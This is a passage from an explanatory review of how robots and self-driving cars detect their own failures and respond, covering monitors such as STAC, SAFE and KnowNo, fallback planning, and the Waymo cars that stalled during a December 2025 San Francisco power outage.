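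STAC checks whether a policy's plans are consistent, rather than comparing images with the training data. The policy plans a series of movements, carries out the first few and then plans again, so consecutive plans overlap in time. Because the policy is partly random, STAC draws many samples of each plan and measures how much the two sets of samples differ where they overlap. The running total described earlier is the sum of these differences. It rises quickly if the robot keeps switching between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right, but an odd-looking box doesn't raise it if the plans stay consistent.

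A robot can also fail while its plans stay consistent, such as when it confidently puts an object in the wrong place. In tests made up mostly of such failures, STAC caught only 44 per cent. The dissertation therefore combines it with a general-purpose vision-language model, which uses a description of the task and a video of the run so far to judge whether the robot is making progress. The combination, called Sentinel, caught 93 per cent, while false alarms rose by 7 per cent.

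The real-world test had a mobile robot push a chair into place, with thresholds set on ten successful runs. It then covered ten successful and ten failed runs:

| Monitor | Failed runs flagged | Successful runs left alone | Average time of alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Variance of the planned movements | 60% | 90% | 10.7 s |
| STAC | 80% | 90% | 9.8 s |
| GPT-4o watching the video | 90% | 100% | 12.9 s |
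| Sentinel | 100% | 90% | 9.6 s |

Ten detections out of ten are compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 70 per cent. The times are measured from the start of the attempt, so they don't show how much warning an operator would get. The dissertation describes its monitor as detecting failures while they occur, not before. GPT-4o also took an average of 14 seconds to respond to a query, which may be acceptable for a stalled robot but not for one about to knock something over. STAC's running total grows with the length of a run, which is the same weakness that *EgoOddball* exposed with its clock.

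### Monitors that learn from failed runs

*SAFE* (2025) describes a monitor that learns from both successful and failed runs. It reads the internal features of a VLA model and estimates the likelihood of failure as a single number. The researchers tested it on tasks absent from its training data, with three VLA models (OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST), in simulation and on real robots. They report that it achieved the best trade-off between accuracy and detection time among the methods they compared.

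*SAFE* presents evidence that the features associated with success and failure are similar across tasks, which bears on the objection about unlabelled failures. If so, a monitor that has learned to recognise a fumbled cup from the model's internal features may also recognise a fumbled plate. It could still miss a failure unlike any in its training data. The approach also requires failed runs, which do little harm when a robot arm drops towels but serious harm when a car hits people.

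Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, tested a failure monitor on inputs outside its training distribution. They ran OpenVLA on five simulated tasks, with 100 runs in each condition. It succeeded in 57 runs with normal images and in 17 with a black rectangle over part of each image. They recorded the activity of one layer of the network at every step and fitted a linear classifier to recognise the steps shortly before a failure.

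In failed runs with the rectangle, the best classifier separated the last 15 steps before the failure from other steps with an AUROC of 0.972. A baseline based on how much OpenVLA's movements varied when the image was altered slightly did no better than chance, at 0.496. When the classifier was applied without refitting to runs in which the camera image jittered instead, its AUROC fell to 0.689. This is still better than chance, but most of the classifier's advantage depended on training with the same kind of disturbance.

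The monitor would probably score below even 0.972 in use. The fitting and test runs shared tasks, starting positions and a random seed, so the classifier may partly have recognised particular runs. Steps just before a failure also tend to come late in a run, so elapsed time alone would rank many of them correctly. Mahato and Ren call their result retrospective and don't claim to have predicted failures in independent runs.

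The warnings would also interrupt a person supervising the robot several times per run. With the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores on normal images, the best classifier issued an average of 3.32 separate warnings per run on those same images. Some may have been justified, since 43 of the 100 runs with normal images failed.

A third disturbance, which changed the colours, produced no failures in 100 runs. A harmless change should have left about 43 failures, as with normal images, so something else must have differed between the conditions. The result is therefore not clear evidence that the policy handles this unfamiliar input well.

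### Comparing predicted with actual observations

World models, mentioned earlier as a way to simulate rare driving scenes, can also help detect failures. The monitor compares the model's prediction of the next camera image, or of a compressed version of it, with the actual image. If the model has learned only from normal operation, a large discrepancy suggests that something has gone wrong. For example, an image of a cable on the floor may be familiar, but it won't match the prediction if the gripper was holding that cable a moment ago.

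*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) uses a world model to detect failures in two-armed robots that handle cables in data centres. Such robots may have several high-resolution cameras running at 60 frames a second, so the model works on compressed images. The model's uncertainty was higher during failures than during normal operation. The paper also introduces a dataset of runs from real fleets, labelled as normal or failed.

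World models don't escape the problem of harmless novelty, because a model may also predict badly when the only thing that has changed is the wallpaper. Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026), in *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*, address part of the problem with two world models, one trained on successful runs and the other on known failures. Each has its own conformal threshold, and the monitor decides as soon as either model's error exceeds its threshold:

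| | Failure model predicts well | Failure model predicts badly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Success model predicts well** | No decision yet | Success |
| **Success model predicts badly** | Known failure | Anomaly |

The robot had to read gauges in an office and on an industrial site. In successful cases, the camera had a clear, centred view of the gauge. Known failures included cases where the gauge was partly hidden or seen from too steep an angle, which can lead to a wrong reading. Anomalies were conditions such as glare, shadow and blur, in which the robot got no reading. Each model learned from only 14 videos, each about ten seconds long.

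With the error measured between compressed images, the monitor correctly classified 41 of 45 successes, 34 of 37 known failures and 48 of 53 anomalies, or about 91 per cent of each. Comparing pixels instead gave 40 to 49 per cent. The results depended heavily on the threshold, which Ho and colleagues set at the 90th percentile of the calibration scores. Moving it to the 95th reduced the share of anomalies classified correctly to 77 per cent and the share of successes to 76. Since they compared seven scores and three thresholds on the same test videos, the best combination would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

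At the 95th percentile, the monitor decided 1.8 to 3.5 seconds earlier, on average, than a human observer. A score based on the Mahalanobis distance was even more accurate, at 90 to 100 per cent, and its decisions came six to nine seconds earlier. In a ten-second video, a decision nine seconds earlier comes almost at the start, when there is little to see. The score therefore seems to be identifying the recording rather than detecting a developing failure, and Ho and colleagues themselves suspect overfitting to the calibration videos. They warn that this score can label a valid but visually different success as an anomaly, the same problem as in the example of the pedestrian under the street lamp.

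Ho and colleagues also ran the monitor with a four-legged Spot robot in an office. The robot used its output to decide whether to move on, return to a gauge later or zoom in. A plain novelty alarm could not have distinguished between these choices. But the models ran on a remote computer, and each classification took about three minutes, mostly because of network delays, so the robot lost the few seconds of warning measured on the recorded videos. The whole system needs only about 1.5 gigabytes of storage, so the researchers expect that it could run on the robot itself.

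## What a robot can do once it is uncertain

Sinha and colleagues point out that a robot must always choose an action, even while a monitor is signalling that a learned component has left its domain of competence. Standing still is also an action, and sometimes it is the worst one available. An alarm is therefore useful only if it improves what the robot does next. The table compares the usual responses, with rough times.

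| Response | Time it takes | What it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slow down or look again | A second or two | Space ahead, and a new view that could settle the doubt |
| Stop | About 10 seconds and 140 metres from 65 mph, braking at 3 m/s² | A place where standing still is safe |
| Switch to a simpler controller | Almost none | A controller that works without the doubtful component |
| Return to familiar states | Several seconds | A way back, and no irreversible change since |
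| Ask a person | Seconds to minutes | A connection, a free person and a safe way to wait |

Slowing down makes most of the other responses easier, since halving a vehicle's speed cuts its braking distance to a quarter. Looking again helps if the uncertainty comes from a poor view, as when a robot sees a grey shape at dusk and can recognise it as a bin once it is five metres away. It helps much less with an object of an unknown class, such as a new kind of scooter.

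A simpler fallback controller must not depend on whatever caused the alarm, so Sinha and colleagues expect that many fallbacks will need redundant equipment or other sources of information. They also warn that a fallback can create new hazards. For example, a delivery drone that lands whenever its vision becomes unreliable may come down on a busy road.

### When stopping is dangerous

Suppose a car's perception becomes unreliable in the middle lane of a freeway. If the car stops there, it becomes a stationary obstacle in fast traffic. Pulling onto the shoulder is safer, but the car first has to find the shoulder and check that it is empty, possibly with the same cameras that caused the alarm. A car that can do this with lidar and a stored map can still pull over. For a car without them, the best option may be to keep following the vehicle ahead at a lower speed until it reaches an exit.

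The right fallback for a robot arm depends on the stage of the task. In *Dreaming the Unseen*, Hu, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained an arm to pour tea, which requires keeping the spout over the cup. If somebody moves the cup during the pour, an arm that freezes will keep pouring tea onto the table, so it should tilt the pot upright before stopping. Freezing is harmless before the arm has picked up the pot.

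### How many false alarms a robot can afford

Even a harmless stop costs time. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, worked out when it pays to stop a robot arm and start its task again. Suppose that a share p of attempts would fail and that the monitor catches a share d of those. Each catch saves S, the cost of finishing a doomed attempt. Each false alarm costs F, mostly for the reset and the replacement attempt. Stopping pays only if the false-alarm rate on good attempts is below

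f* = p/(1 − p) × d × S/F

If one attempt in ten fails, the monitor catches every failure and S is a fifth of F, then f* is 2.2 per cent. For the two policies in the main simulations, the break-even false-alarm rate was only 2.0 to 3.3 per cent, even with an ideal detector that identified every failure at once. One real monitor counted the steps since the arm last made progress, and its threshold was meant to give 5 per cent false alarms. Acting on its alarms cost more per completed task than never intervening.

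This calculation counts only the time lost to a failure. If each failure also caused damage equivalent to one false alarm, f* in the example would rise above 10 per cent. Many more unnecessary stops are therefore justified for a car that might hit someone than for an arm that might drop a block, provided that the stops are safe.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also tested whether failing attempts could still be saved. They stored the simulator's state every 8 or 10 steps, then restored it and tried different continuations, 128,340 in all. In one group of 66 failed attempts, 14 contained a moment from which the policy had at least an even chance of success if it continued. When the arm instead followed a script of pausing, sometimes releasing what it held, and backing away, the number rose to 34. In other conditions, the same script made recovery less likely. Whether an alarm comes early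 enough can therefore depend on how the robot responds.

### Keeping a safe plan open while a slower model reasons

A fast detector can flag an unusual scene, but it can't usually tell whether the scene is dangerous. A large language model often can, though it may take seconds to answer. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, combined the two in a system called AESOP, which works as follows on a delivery drone:

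1. Before deployment, engineers collect observations from normal flights. An object detector turns each image into a short description, and a small language model turns the description into a list of numbers, its embedding.
2. In flight, the drone compares each new embedding with the stored ones. It raises an alarm if the new one is less similar to its closest matches than 95 per cent of normal observations are to theirs.
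3. The planner keeps updating the normal route and one or more recovery routes, each ending in a safe region such as a spare landing site. All the recovery routes share their first K seconds, where K is the longest the large model should take to answer.
4. After an alarm, the drone follows the shared stretch while the large model decides whether to carry on or which safe region to use.
5. The drone then resumes its task or takes the chosen recovery route.

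The drone tends to slow down on the shared stretch, because at lower speed it can still reach several regions. Sinha and Elhafsi's group proved that if a recovery route exists at the start, at least one will always remain available, and that the drone will reach the chosen region within a fixed time of the alarm. The proof assumes that the model of the drone's motion is accurate and that an answer arrives within K seconds.

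In 500 simulated scenarios with K set at 1.5 seconds, AESOP reached the region chosen by the language model every time. An earlier planner that kept a fallback available but did not account for the model's delay did so in 23 per cent of scenarios, and one that looked for a recovery route only after detecting danger did so in 15 per cent. These figures measure whether the drone could carry out the decision, not whether it was right. In a separate test on written air-taxi scenarios, GPT-4 called for a fallback in 89 per cent of dangerous anomalies and 10 per cent of harmless ones.

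The fast stage took about 0.05 seconds on the drone's own computer. Over the network, GPT-3.5 Turbo took an average of 3.1 seconds to answer and GPT-4 took 18.9. A drone moving at 2.5 metres a second travels about 8 metres while waiting for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 47 metres while waiting for GPT-4. Newer models may well answer faster, but engineers still have to set K according to the slowest plausible reply.

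On a real drone, an unfamiliar keyboard on the ground set off the fast detector, and the language model correctly let the landing go ahead. When another drone was sitting on the landing pad, the model sent the drone elsewhere. The fast detector may be the weaker part in a new place. In a driving simulator, a version that compared images directly flagged 5 per cent of normal scenes when its stored examples covered the same routes and 57 per cent when they didn't, so on unfamiliar routes a car would be waiting for the slow model more often than not.

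### How a robot decides to ask for help

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, developed a rule called KnowNo for robots that use a language model to plan. Their example is a robot told to put "the bowl" in a microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal one are both on the counter. The robot decides whether to ask in four steps:

1. The language model reads a description of the scene and proposes four next steps. The software adds a fifth option, that the right step is not on the list.
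2. The model assigns a probability to each option.
3. The software keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, the ranking method described earlier for limiting false alarms. The researchers labelled the right step in 400 example scenarios and recorded the probability that the model gave it. For a target of 85 per cent, they choose a threshold that this probability reaches in about 85 per cent of the examples, or slightly more to allow for sampling variation. If the threshold is 0.2 and the model gives the plastic bowl 0.6 and the metal bowl 0.3, both exceed the threshold and the robot asks for help. If the model gives them 0.9 and 0.05, only the plastic bowl does, and the robot goes ahead.

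For tasks with several steps, KnowNo scores each example by the lowest probability the model gave to any of its correct steps. Each whole task then counts as one observation, so its steps need not be independent.

| Test on real robots | Target | Correct plan | Task completed | Help requested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sorting food, KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps, 92% of trials |
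| Sorting food, never asking | None | 41% | 38% | None |
| Kitchen tasks, KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% of trials |
| Kitchen tasks, never asking | None | 62% | 51% | None |

A simpler rule, which adds options from most to least probable until their combined probability passes a set level, produced equally good plans, but with it the robot asked for help in 72 per cent of the food-sorting steps and 81 per cent of the kitchen trials. The help rates are high partly because Ren and colleagues deliberately made the instructions ambiguous. The guarantee covers the choice of step and not the arm's movements, which explains the gap between 87 and 76 per cent in the kitchen. The guarantee still holds with a worse language model, but the person has to help more often. When Ren and colleagues switched to GPT-3.5, the plans were still correct 87 per cent of the time, and the robot would have asked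 for help in 86 per cent of trials.

But the guarantee holds only if new scenarios come from the same distribution as the 400 examples, so it doesn't cover novel situations, where help may matter most. If the model is confidently wrong about a strange scene, it leaves only one option on the list, and the robot doesn't ask for help. The guarantee also assumes that people answer correctly, which the remote assistant in the Austin school-bus incident did not.

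A robot can also hand over control without estimating its uncertainty. *Assistron* (2026) describes an arm that reaches towards an object by itself and gives a person control of the gripper just before contact, when precision matters most. Overconfidence therefore can't prevent a handover, but the person has to help with every contact. *VLAConf* (2026) instead uses low confidence to trigger a short handover to a stronger policy. In its main comparison, however, runs were chosen for help based on scores of their complete recordings, which a robot doesn't have while it is working.

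### A supervising model and the limits of recovery

Some newer systems replace the person with a general-purpose AI model. *Body and Soul* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-6 Astra to supervise robot policies in simulated kitchens without retraining them. By default the policy controls the robot, and the supervisor checks its progress about every eight seconds. If the robot stalls or goes for the wrong object, the supervisor rewords the instruction. If that fails, it writes a short program to move the arm, then returns control to the policy. In one episode the policy kept picking up a knife instead of a vegetable peeler, so the supervisor moved the gripper to the peeler and let the policy finish.

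Supervision raised the success rate of one policy from 57.5 to 70.5 per cent over 200 scenes. It rescued 37 of the policy's 85 failures but lost 11 of its 115 successes. If b is the policy's own success rate, r the share of its successes that survive supervision and s the share of its failures that supervision rescues, then

success with supervision = b × r + (1 − b) × s

Unnecessary interventions do more harm when the policy is better. With the same rescue rate, a policy that succeeded 95 per cent of the time would have to keep nearly 98 per cent of its successes to break even.

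Detecting trouble was often not enough for the robot to recover. In a separate check, 22 of 35 failed attempts at a skill still didn't reach their goal after the supervisor stepped in. *RESETTLE* (2026), which describes a recovery method that uses small corrections, shows runs that failed because contact made the situation worse, the gripper held the object badly, time ran out or the arm was pursuing the wrong goal. Another small correction does little to fix a wrong goal. An alarm that also identifies the type of failure may help the robot choose a better response. In a simulated demonstration in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), a monitor warned that an arm was about to put a bowl in the wrong compartment, and steering the arm to the left saved the run.

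### Returning to a familiar situation

Hu and colleagues' robot can recover when an object is displaced. When its world model's prediction differs too much from the real observation, the arm stops and waits for the object to settle. A separate tracking program measures how far the object has moved, say 20 centimetres to the left, and the arm shifts by the same amount. The policy then carries out its usual movements as though the object had never moved, using the world model's predicted observations, which still resemble its training data. Afterwards the arm shifts back, and the policy returns to real observations.

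In real-robot tests, this method succeeded in an average of 83.3 per cent of trials, against 3.3 per cent for a baseline policy with the same tracking and shift but no predicted observations. That is 25 successes in 30 trials against one:

| Task, ten trials each | With predicted observations | Baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Press a button | 100% | 10% |
| Pour tea | 90% | 0% |
| Stack two blocks | 60% | 0% |

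The difference is far too large to be due to chance, although with six successes in ten on the blocks, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 26 to 88 per cent. The test covered one kind of surprise, somebody moving a known object outside its training area during the task, and didn't include new kinds of object. The researchers also showed the robot finishing two of the tasks while they blocked the camera by hand, but they didn't report a success rate for those trials.

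With the objects in their usual places, the robot completed 76.7 per cent of trials even when it used no real observations after the first few. This is evidence of a good world model, but it also suggests that these tasks need little feedback once the robot has located the objects. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies heavily on the tracker, has to start in a familiar situation and struggles if the gripper slips or several things go wrong at once.

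### Learning from uncertain cases

An uncertain case can also improve the classifier if somebody labels it. Triebel, Grimmett and colleagues tested this on traffic lights in images from Paris in *Driven Learning for Driving* (2013). In each round, a classifier examined 1,000 image patches and picked up to 50 with a normalised entropy above 0.97, meaning it gave both classes a probability between about 0.4 and 0.6. Those patches joined the training set for the next round with their correct labels, which stood in for a person's answers.

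The IVM, which averages over many models, started with a lower F1 score than the SVM, which keeps one, but overtook it by the third round and stayed ahead, on average over 100 runs. Choosing uncertain patches also improved both classifiers faster than choosing patches at random.

A second experiment measured the quality of the questions separately from the quality of the classifier. Each classifier chose patches, and the researchers then trained new classifiers of both types on each selection. Both types had better precision and recall when trained on the IVM's choices. The gain was statistically significant but small, at most a few percentage points, because all the scores were already above 95 per cent.

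The robot never asks about its confident mistakes. If a classifier labels a pedestrian "clear" with a probability of 0.95, its normalised entropy is 0.29, far below 0.97, and the robot doesn't ask anyone to label the image. The same thing happens in the next round, so the error can persist however many questions the robot asks. LogitBoost gave its wrong answers on unfamiliar road signs probabilities close to 1, so a robot using it would have asked about hardly any of them.

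Finding a classifier's confident errors requires a source of labels that doesn't depend on its uncertainty, such as a second sensor or checks on a random sample of its confident answers. Random checks are slow: if one confident answer in 1,000 is wrong, labelling 50 per round will uncover about one mistake every 20 rounds. Saving data only after accidents would also yield few examples because, as Sinha and colleagues note in their system-level paper, a reliable robot rarely fails as a whole, even if its learned components often make errors.

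### How retraining changes the detector

Adding labelled cases changes what counts as unfamiliar. Once the training set contains 500 foggy images, a detector should probably stop flagging fog. Retraining a deep network also changes the features it computes, so class means and thresholds from the old network no longer apply. Engineers have to recalculate them using a fresh sample of ordinary operation. If they set the new threshold using the images the robot asked about, it will probably be too high, because those images are unusually hard.

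Removing old data changes the reference as well. Triebel and colleagues kept the training set at 550 examples by discarding the ones that were least informative to the classifier in the latest round. Performance didn't suffer over ten rounds, but they warn that two examples can each seem dispensable even though losing both would matter.

In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, Domberg and Schildbach (2026) automated the whole cycle of detecting a change and retraining. A world model predicts what the robot will observe and how well it will do, and unusually large errors trigger retraining of both the policy and the world model. The retraining leaves out data from before the change, since they may no longer describe the robot accurately.

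Researchers moved a model car from simulation to a real track, where it drove jerkily and crashed. Its driving stabilised after about eight minutes of retraining, and its performance approached the level it had reached in simulation after roughly another half an hour. The researchers then put socks on the rear wheels to make them slip. The car's reward fell by about 20 per cent, and it learned to drive slightly slower. The drop in reward was a clearer warning than the average error in predicted observations, which barely changed because averaging across all the measurements masked a large error in the car's rate of turning.

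After enough retraining, slippery wheels are normal to the world model and no longer trigger an alarm. Engineers want this if the change is permanent, but a robot with a failing joint may learn to limp and stop reporting the fault. Domberg and Schildbach suggest that a factory inspection robot should adapt only enough to reach a safe place and wait for a mechanic, whereas a rover on another planet may have to keep going. They acknowledge that their car has to repeat a mistake several times before it learns to avoid it, which rules out this kind of learning near people unless something else prevents dangerous actions.

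### When a whole fleet asks at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit San Francisco, affecting 130,000 customers at one point. Videos showed several Waymo cars standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). The cars' software was designed to treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car would ask for confirmation first.

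Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in requests. The resulting backlog delayed some answers and added to the congestion. Waymo eventually suspended the service, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

A remote assistance system can quickly become overloaded when cars ask for help more often. Suppose 1,000 cars share 20 remote assistants and each answer takes 30 seconds. If each car asks one question per hour of driving, about eight assistants are busy on average and hardly any car has to wait. If dark junctions raise this to ten questions per hour of driving, each car drives for only six minutes between questions. The assistants can give at most 2,400 answers an hour, or one per car every 25 minutes. Each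 car therefore spends about 19 of every 25 minutes standing still, so about 760 cars are blocking the road at any moment.

Staffing for the average day fails because the requests for help have a common cause. If each of 1,000 cars independently had a 1 per cent chance of needing help at a given moment, more than 25 would almost never need it together. But cars with the same software are not independent. In *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, Yoshida quotes Koopman's point that "computer drivers all react the same way". Even if 98 per cent of a fleet of 1,000 handle an emergency correctly, he notes, the other 20 are still a lot of cars in trouble.

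Some stopped robotaxis have also blocked other robotaxis, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Clearing such a jam may require moving certain cars first, which is difficult if the software and remote assistants handle each car separately.

Waymo said it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its fleet was smaller. It responded to the outage by giving its cars information about regional power cuts, so they could cross junctions with failed traffic lights more decisively. This reduces the load on the assistants when they are busiest, but it makes the whole fleet depend on the same information. If that information is wrong, many cars may make the same mistake without requesting confirmation.

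In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argues that after a badly handled blackout, regulators should demand some proof that the cars can cope with an earthquake. He also wants companies to rehearse for emergencies, and told Yoshida that he favours a full-scale drill in San Francisco, like the ones US airports must hold every three years. An earthquake could also damage roads and cut the phone network, so the cars could need more remote help but be unable to request it.
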